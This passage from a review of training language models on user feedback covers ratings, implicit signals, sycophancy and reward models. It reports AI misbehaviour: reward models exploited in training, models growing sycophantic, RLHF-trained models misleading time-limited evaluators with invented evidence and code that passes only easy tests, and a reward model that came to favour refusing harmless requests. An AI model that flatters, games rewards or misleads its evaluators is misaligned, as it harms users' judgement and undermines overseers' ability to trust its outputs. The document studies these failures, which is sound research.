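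The failure of version 12 in November 2024 was another reason for caution. In a seven-day trial, it left engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) almost unchanged and cut engagement depth (how much active users did) by 2.9%. Yet the main reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's for 70.7% of real users' messages, compared with 43.7% of messages from internal testing. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. That model had learned from annotators' preferences, so the failure illustrates the risk of optimising any reward model too hard and is little evidence about thumbs or hearts in particular.

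Nie and colleagues now try to keep this win rate below 65%. Their results don't fully support that limit, because versions 11 and 14 reached 66.5% and 68.1% and still increased engagement substantially. Version 12 stood out for the large gap between its scores on users' messages and on internal ones.

### Replies that the model never wrote

Schnabel and colleagues distinguish selection by users from selection by the system. An online shop can record how likely its software was to show each product, but it has to estimate how likely customers were to rate it. Similarly, an assistant's developers can calculate how likely the model was to write a particular reply. That calculation doesn't help if the probability was close to zero. If an assistant almost never asks clarifying questions, its log can't show whether users would welcome them, just as clicks can't show whether a document ranked below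 the cut-off is relevant.

The log also changes with each new version of the assistant. One of Meta's preference models, trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024, agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch but only 56% to 58% of those from three later batches, not much better than guessing. Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, one on messages from the latest version's conversations and the other on messages from earlier versions. The copy trained on the recent messages achieved 10.6% more engagement depth. Old feedback seems to become less useful quickly, though the new versions of the assistant may not be the only reason, since users and their interests may have changed over the same months.

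### When silence means success

A search that ends without a click may still have succeeded, because the results page can answer the question by itself, for instance by showing the weather. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) called this good abandonment. Search engineers had long treated a search without a click as a failure.

To estimate how common it was, they sampled searches from Google's logs in the United States, China and Japan where the user didn't click a result or search again within 24 hours. They judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need.

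| Country | Mobile searches | PC searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits. When the researchers checked Google's actual results for these searches, the page clearly or possibly contained the answer for 70% of the mobile and 56% of the PC searches. They couldn't tell from the log whether users had found it.

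Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, gave 60 people short tasks on a phone, such as converting units or finding a sports score, and asked them whether they were satisfied. Participants clicked on nothing after 95% of their searches but were satisfied with 194 of the 274 tasks (71%). The researchers had chosen tasks that a results page could answer, so good abandonment, in which users leave satisfied without clicking, is probably less common in ordinary use. Even in this study, not clicking was often a bad sign, since participants needed an average of 2.2 searches per task and the researchers counted every search before the last as unsuccessful.

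Williams and colleagues then used people's scrolling and what was on the screen to tell good abandonment from bad, and were right 75% of the time. Satisfaction was slightly lower when people swiped more, but it had no significant correlation with total time on the page. Human judges also found the task hard. Two judges who saw a search, its results and the searches before and after it agreed only 73% of the time on whether the user was satisfied.

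Silence is even harder to interpret with an assistant, because the reply is usually meant to be the whole answer, so a satisfied user may have nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues note that people rarely copy replies in open-ended conversation, whether they like them or not. Leaving is ambiguous too. Someone who stops chatting with an AI character may be bored, while someone who leaves after asking how long to boil an egg probably got what they needed. A model trained to predict whether users continue would give both replies a low score.

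When few people rate replies, the lack of a rating is almost no evidence of whether a reply satisfied the user. In the coding example, 792 of the 982 unrated replies (81%) satisfied the user, compared with 80% of all coding replies. For companionship, the figures are 58% and 60%. A classifier that treats silence as a negative label would mark nearly all satisfying replies as failures. Some newer methods model the reasons for silence instead.

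### Who presses the buttons

*Constraining Participation* (2024), a case study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, describes rating replies as a voluntary way for users to take part in developing a model. Users who rate replies may differ from those who don't in age, language or experience, but companies have published little about who gives ratings.

More is known about how unevenly people use assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share them. The middle half of these users had between 15 and 193 conversations each. They came from an online work platform, so they don't represent their countries, but a spread this wide means a minority can supply most of the feedback. For example, if one user in ten has 200 conversations and the rest have 10 each, the heavy users account for 69% of conversations.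 If they also rate twice as often per conversation, they supply 82% of the ratings.

Their tastes may not be very different, though. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed 2,333 ordinary users and 1,743 heavy users and found mostly small differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes in its voice or personality. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed people who also ignore feedback buttons.

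Developers can limit how much any one source contributes. Nie and colleagues, for example, allow no single AI character to supply more than 3% of the conversations they select for training. A similar limit on each user's ratings would reduce the influence of heavy users, but it wouldn't add the opinions of people who never rate.

Sparse ratings are also easy to manipulate. In the coding example, a coordinated group could raise the approval rate from 44% to 64% by pressing thumbs-up on ten more replies, 1% of the total. There is little public evidence on how often people try this with assistants. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in the data for their heart-prediction model and did no major filtering, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases. Filtering can cause bias if it removes sincere users whose behaviour looks suspicious.

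## Does a satisfied user mean a correct answer?

Even if no ratings were missing and a company knew how every user felt about every reply, it would not know which replies were correct.

### Why the two come apart

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether their lease lets them leave six months early. They ask because they can't interpret the clause themselves, so they are unlikely to notice if the assistant misreads it. If they rate the reply, they do so within minutes, but the landlord may not object for weeks. They are also hoping for a yes. They can therefore give a sincere thumbs-up to a confident but mistaken yes, and may leave a correct no unrated.

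Hired annotators may not understand leases either. But a company can give them time and reference material, and they have no personal reason to want the answer to be yes.

### What a complete set of ratings would measure

In the notation used earlier, the log records the user's reaction, *Y*, but not whether the user liked the reply, *Y*\*. If engineers know the propensity ρ, they can average *Y*/ρ to get P(*Y*\* = 1), the share of users who like the reply. At best, reweighting recovers this share, which does not measure whether the reply is correct.

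To see how far satisfaction can drift from correctness, let *q* be the share of a model's replies that are correct. Let *a* be the share of correct replies that satisfy the user, and *f* the share of wrong replies that do. Then

P(*Y*\* = 1) = *aq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

The invented figures below compare two models, one of which writes more persuasively.

| | Plain model | Persuasive model |
|---|---|---|
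| Correct replies (*q*) | 70% | 60% |
| Correct replies that satisfy (*a*) | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong replies that satisfy (*f*) | 40% | 70% |
| All replies that satisfy | 75% | 85% |

The persuasive model makes more mistakes but satisfies more people. If only 2% of users leave ratings, a perfect correction for selection bias will recover the satisfaction rates of 75% and 85% among all users, and the company will still choose the worse model.

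The formula has the same form as the one for trust bias in search, so the affine correction has an equivalent here:

*q* = (P(*Y*\* = 1) − *f*)/(*a* − *f*),

which gives the right answer for both models if engineers know *a* and *f*. But measuring those two rates requires a set of replies that someone has already checked for correctness. The rates also depend on how the model writes, which training changes, whereas in search they depended on a result's rank. If engineers measured *a* and *f* on the plain model and applied them to the persuasive one, they would conclude that 90% of its replies were correct instead of 60%.

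Training can raise satisfaction by making more replies correct or by making wrong replies more convincing. In the plain model, raising correctness by ten percentage points raises satisfaction by five points, while raising *f* by ten points raises it by three. On harder questions, where only 30% of replies are correct, the same rise in *f* adds seven points, so making wrong replies more convincing raises satisfaction more than an equal gain in correctness does.

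Correcting for selection can make feedback a worse guide to correctness. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same wrong answer. Of these, 100 notice the mistake, and 30 of them press thumbs-down. The other 900 are satisfied, and 9 of them press thumbs-up. The raw approval rate is 23%, low enough to suggest that something is wrong. Weighting the groups to correct for their different response rates raises it to 90%, which accurately measures satisfaction but gives less weight to the users who found the error.

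### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

The tenant's wish for a yes matters for training only if such wishes affect many people's choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in Anthropic's data on which replies people found more helpful. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply the person preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. People tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs when the other features were held fixed.

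However, agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in three datasets, including the one from Anthropic. A language model assessed whether each user claim was valid, then rated each reply on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

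| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowd workers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who wrote their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In every dataset, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which makes it less likely that human feedback broadly trains models to flatter.

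Their breakdown by type of claim gives weaker support for this in Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like production feedback. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
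| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high (16.3 points) as when they were low (7.8 points). Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 examples, which would put the margin of error above ten points, so their exact order is uncertain. But there is no evidence in these figures that real users stop rewarding agreement when they need correcting.

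Training can amplify even a weak preference. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.36 points under Bradley-Terry. In the earlier flattery example, a lead of this size would raise flattery from 20% of replies to 51% at an optimisation pressure of 4. This assumes that the reward model learns to favour agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this risk, since data full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to link agreement with reward in general.

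Other stages of training also produce sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of their development. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After that step, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

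These models learned from fixed, published datasets, so the results can't show how training on ratings from a live product would affect a model. But they suggest that a company could remove all flattery from its feedback and still have a sycophantic model.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Preference data can't show whether an assistant's agreement leaves users worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

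In two of the studies, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the person. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that followed the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, much as a user does when rating a single answer.

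| Effect of the supportive replies | First imagined-dispute study | Second imagined-dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. They trusted the model more, for both its competence and its integrity. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

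The supportive replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so participants had little chance of noticing the problem from within the conversation. In the study's 2025 preprint, participants were about equally likely to describe the supportive and critical models as objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

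In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. They did not include a neutral version, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned, and a tactful reply that raised the other person's side might have scored as well as the flattering one.

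It is also unclear who was right in the live conversations, because participants chose conflicts similar to examples that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. The imagined disputes have a clearer benchmark, but it reflects one forum's opinion. In both settings, people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise, so a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to prefer such replies.

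### Judging answers against the clock

Researchers can compare approval with correctness directly when questions have known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward. *R*\* is correctness, *R*^human is approval from people with limited time, and *R*^train is the automatic score that training maximises, usually from a model that imitates those people's judgements. Reweighting can bring *R*^train closer to *R*^human, but it doesn't close the gap between *R*^human and *R*\*.

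The researchers measured this gap before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had an incentive, which ordinary users lack, to be careful.

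For the reading task, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar answers. In a pilot for the programming task, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
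| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so in the earlier notation, training raised *f* and left *q* almost the same. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator.

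However, there is good reason to doubt the increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They dispute that these experiments demonstrated an incentive to mislead people, but not that optimising for human feedback creates one.

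Their criticism concerns the training, so the measurements from before training may still hold. Evaluators approved 41% to 47% of the original models' wrong answers about the passages. They misjudged 41% to 43% of the original models' answers overall, while guessing would have misjudged about half. Even with the source text in front of them and money at stake, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones in three minutes. Most chatbot users have no source text and no money at stake, though many of their questions are also easier.

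### How ratings change when users notice the harm

User ratings of deployed Claude models show a similar gap. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, the assistant might confirm a groundless suspicion that someone is following the user, declare the user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a romance for the user to send. Even the most common type of severe case, potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled from December 2025.

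The researchers used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in moderate and severe cases with the average for all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

| What the conversation could distort | Ratings where harm was possible | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
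|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The difference between the rows fits the three targets described at the start: what users like at the time, what they endorse later, and what is correct. Users who regretted an action had changed their minds, and their ratings reflected this. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they remained satisfied. A rating collected weeks later might therefore capture more of the regret, but it would miss mistakes users never discover.

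The method partly explains the reversal. The classifier often identified harm from an expression of regret, and people who have just told an assistant that they regret its advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result is still useful because it shows how much has to happen before a rating reflects the harm. The user must act, see the consequences, recognise the assistant's part in them, and return to the same conversation, and many people will never do all four.

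The comparison also can't show that users preferred the harmful replies to better ones, because nobody knows how they would have rated an alternative. People discussing relationships may give more generous ratings than people debugging code, although the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area. Anthropic adds that the rated conversations probably overrepresent very good and very bad ones.

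A further test suggests that a reward model can be less biased than raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the one scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection did not change the share of harmful replies much.

### When satisfaction is a good guide

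For many requests, such as whether a birthday poem has the right tone or a summary is short enough, the user is the best judge of the response. A company that replaced users' ratings with annotators' ratings would correct some factual mistakes but misunderstand what many people wanted.

Researchers can misjudge users' needs too. In one test case from *Who's in Charge?*, a parent whose three-year-old is having a tantrum over the television asks whether to give in. Both replies recommend keeping the television off. One gives direct instructions, and the other adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going. The reward model scored the direct reply higher, and the study counts this as a preference for disempowerment. A parent with a screaming child might reasonably want instructions, and their thumbs-up would be a sound judgement of what helped.

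Complaints can also be better evidence than praise. If every user in the first example rates honestly, 72% of complaints about the plain model and 80% of complaints about the persuasive model follow a wrong answer. But users complain about 60% of the plain model's wrong answers and only 30% of the persuasive model's. Developers can therefore use complaints to find errors, but a fall in complaints may only mean that the errors have become harder to see.

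Satisfaction should follow correctness more closely where users can test an answer. If a spreadsheet formula returns error messages, the user knows at once that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues' results from before training are consistent with this. Evaluators misjudged 31% of the programs, which they could run, compared with over 40% of the reading answers. The two tasks also differed in difficulty, time limit and type of evaluator, so being able to run the code may explain only part of the difference.

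Even then, people check only some of what matters. The evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with true correctness. They correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests, at 0.59, which is close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. Approval from someone who has run the code is therefore good evidence that it handles simple cases, but weaker evidence that it handles the rest.

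Some users can't judge an answer directly but can tell whether it helped them do something. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied this at the shopping site eBay by trying to improve automatic translation with two kinds of logged feedback. Users' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. Feedback from a task in which people searched across languages improved the system's performance on that task and on standard measures of translation quality.

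The ratings may have failed because users were careless rather than consistently biased, so their failure is only indirect evidence of a gap between satisfaction and correctness. The search task plausibly worked better because shoppers can tell whether they have found the shoes they were looking for, while those who need a translation often can't read the original to check its accuracy.

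## Are users' later messages and actions a better signal than ratings?

Users also show what they thought of a reply by what they do next. They complain, ask the question again, keep the code or delete it. In the eBay study, training on shoppers' behaviour in a search task improved the translations, but training on their star ratings did not. Search engineers had similarly looked beyond clicks because a click shows only that a result looked promising.

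### What searchers do after a click

*Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people's behaviour matched how satisfied they said they were. According to *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013), the best predictions combined clicks, dwell time (how long someone stays on a page) and the way the session ended. Short visits tended to mean dissatisfaction.

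Engineers turned this into a rule of thumb that counts a click only if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) questions using a single threshold. Hassan and colleagues give an example where the 30-second rule fails. Someone searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, clicked a result, spent 36 seconds on the page and then searched again with more detail. The page described a different accident, which had happened two years earlier.

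In web search, a quick second query can be a sign that the first one failed. In a week of search logs, Hassan and colleagues looked at queries that the same person followed within five minutes with another query sharing at least one word. After these first queries, people clicked a result and stayed on it for 30 seconds or more 30% less often than average. A model that used only pairs of queries predicted satisfaction better than models that used only clicks, and a model that used both did best. But someone looking up the heights of several celebrities will type similar queries in quick succession even if every answer is on the results page.

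Users also ask again in chat, but dwell time transfers less well because long replies take longer to read. A user who reads at 240 words a minute will pass the 30-second mark by finishing any reply longer than 120 words, whether or not it helped.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several simple signals on logs of 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system kept the one with the highest score. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and a language model labelled how the replies behaved.

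| Signal in the user's next message | Wins minus losses against the original bot (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for messages that got any reply made the bot more controversial, possibly because people respond to provocation. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, crowd workers most preferred the bot selected for long user messages, even though it gave more unfriendly replies, so an overall preference test can miss a change in behaviour. The joy signal halved the share of controversial bot replies, but optimising hard for it would risk rewarding flattery.

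Continuing the conversation has some use as a signal, since it helped select training replies for Meta's AI characters. But Nie and colleagues say using such signals as rewards in reinforcement learning remains an open research question.

### Reading feedback in follow-up messages

Language models can now classify users' later messages by meaning instead of by length or mood. Usually, a model is given a conversation and a list of definitions, and it assigns each later user message to a category. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five kinds of feedback: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting a mistake, and asking for something the reply left out.

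The data came from two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing models rather than doing their own work.

Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how it is defined. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also analysed WildChat, with very different results.

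| Study | Who classified the messages | What counted as feedback | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A language model (10,000 messages) | Clear criticism or approval | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | A language model | Also refining or clarifying the request | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers (34 conversations) | Also rephrasing and asking for missing details | 92% |

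Long conversations explain part of the highest figure. Almost half of the messages used to calculate it came from the fifth turn or later, and 85 of those 86 messages contained feedback. Jin and colleagues also found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback. A few people struggling with one task can therefore supply much of the data.

Praise is rare in follow-up messages when studies count it separately. Peng and colleagues classified 17% of follow-ups as negative and only 1% as positive, whereas about three-quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive. The products and users differ, but the way people can respond probably also contributes to the gap. Users can quickly show approval by pressing a button, but they have to write another message if they need a better answer.

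The classifiers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their own labels for 109 full conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. Peng and colleagues used a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, inspected a sample of 200, and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate.

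### Complaints about good replies and praise for bad ones

Even a perfect classifier would recover only what the user expressed, which depends on what they asked for. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, such as whether they were specific and whether they required problem-solving. In the Chatbot Arena data, prompts whose replies drew praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those whose replies drew complaints and 0.31 for random prompts. Many of the praised conversations were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it further. A reward model trained on this praise would learn to favour harmful compliance.

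In WildChat, by contrast, prompts that led to praise scored slightly above average, at 0.33 against 0.31, perhaps because users were pleased when a model handled a demanding request. But in both datasets, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest.

Complaints can mislead in the opposite direction. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a model had correctly refused a harmful request. Other complaints state a preference the user hadn't mentioned. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This feedback is useful for personalising later replies to that user, but it doesn't justify giving everyone else vegan recipes.

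Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide which user complaints in real conversations should apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. This suggests that roughly half of these complaints would be poor evidence for a general reward model.

### Does training on complaints help?

Users who complain often explain what was wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. To test whether this helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies from older, weaker models, giving it either the user's request alone or the request, the original reply and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewrites, using 20,000 conversations for each version. For comparison, they also trained models with KTO, which makes praised replies more likely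 and criticised replies less likely without rewriting them.

The table gives the results for WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. A language model graded the answers on both.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
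| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Rewrites for random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Rewrites for requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since rewrites for random requests were enough to produce it. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores but lowered both WildBench scores considerably. With the Chatbot Arena data, complaints again lowered WildBench scores and improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. The researchers suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which hurts when the request is already fully specified.

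Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good replies, for example by deleting the part of a database command that restricts it to inactive users. Two models then tried to repair the replies, with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the test on replies that had drawn real complaints.

| | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback |
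|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases in which only the version with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which version was better. The stronger model should have chosen the repaired version every time, but for Gemini 3 Flash's repairs it did so in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints.

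This could explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewrite for the Chatbot Arena conversations, it preferred the one based on the complaint 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint and 48% of the time when it could. The argument is less convincing for the WildBench losses, because those tests used new requests that nobody had complained about. The evidence from real complaints is also weaker than it looks, because the automated check of whether a reply was repaired agreed poorly with people's judgements in those cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although it agreed well for planted errors (0.81).

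Jin and colleagues got better results by filtering. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own replies in response to users' complaints, and kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original and the pair passed further quality checks. They then trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The models also received a summary of each user's past preferences. In tests on held-out WildChat users, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original ChatGPT replies 54.9% of the time, up from 31.3% before training. With rewrites made without the complaints, the figure was 47.3%.

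Without the filter, the gain was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Most of the benefit from the complaints therefore depended on filtering them with a conventional reward model, and any bias in that model affects which complaints are kept.

The same method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this was with simulated users who pointed to mistakes that human annotators had already found in the solutions. Someone who needs help with a maths problem often can't point out the mistakes in a solution.

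### Learning without labels

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* avoids classifying messages at all. Its method compares how likely the model was to write each token of its reply before and after it sees the user's follow-up:

training signal for a token = log [P(token | conversation, follow-up) ÷ P(token | conversation)].

If the follow-up lowers a token's probability from 50% to 10%, the signal is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. In the earlier example of the user who wanted only YES or NO, the extra words after "YES" get negative signals.

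Training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations gave mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions.

The method works only as well as the model's reaction to the follow-up. If a user wrongly "corrects" a true statement and the model accepts the correction, training makes the model less likely to produce the true statement and reinforces the user's mistake.

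### A reward model built from messages

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a general reward model, WildReward. Gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five levels, from clear rejection to clear satisfaction. The researchers recovered about 12,000 positive examples from the unclear middle level by looking for messages close to a positive one on the same topic, then discarded the rest of that level. The final dataset contained 186,000 replies labeled from 1 to 4.

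WildReward predicts the probability that a label exceeds each level, and adds these probabilities up:

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method uses the order of the labels and doesn't need pairs of replies.

The 8-billion-parameter version did best on tests where style can mislead. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer despite features such as length, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a benchmark of human preferences, it was about average, at 62.5%. Training Llama-3.1-8B with it raised that model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4.

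Complaints about justified refusals had a surprisingly large effect, even though there were only 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. The test without a correction for them used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the model.

| Correct choice | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Answer a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

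Without the correction, WildReward favoured answering almost every request. The correction made it much better at recognising justified refusals, but also made it favour refusing harmless requests more often. A small share of biased labels can evidently do great damage when nearly all of them concern the same behaviour.

It is hard to say how much of WildReward's success comes from user feedback. When a user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the reply positive or negative based on the reply's quality. Some labels may therefore come from the language model's assessment rather than the user's. The researchers don't report how many labels were made this way, or how WildReward performs without them.

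### Code that people accept or keep

Actions don't need a language model to interpret them. Cursor Tab's reward, described earlier, makes a suggestion worth showing only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. This threshold reflects a judgement that one useful suggestion is worth three unwanted interruptions. A company that thought interruptions were twice as bad would double the penalty for a rejected suggestion to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 40%.

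Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Withholding 21% of suggestions would raise the acceptance rate by 27% if users would have rejected all of them. The model therefore either chose almost perfectly what to withhold or, more plausibly, also wrote better suggestions.

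Users respond to every suggestion Tab shows within seconds, so missing feedback is much less of a problem than with thumbs ratings. JetBrains has also used feedback from real-world use to train its code-completion models (*Mellum*, 2025). But acceptance still depends on presentation, as users' preference for the top completion in Copilot Arena showed. People can also accept code they later have to fix.

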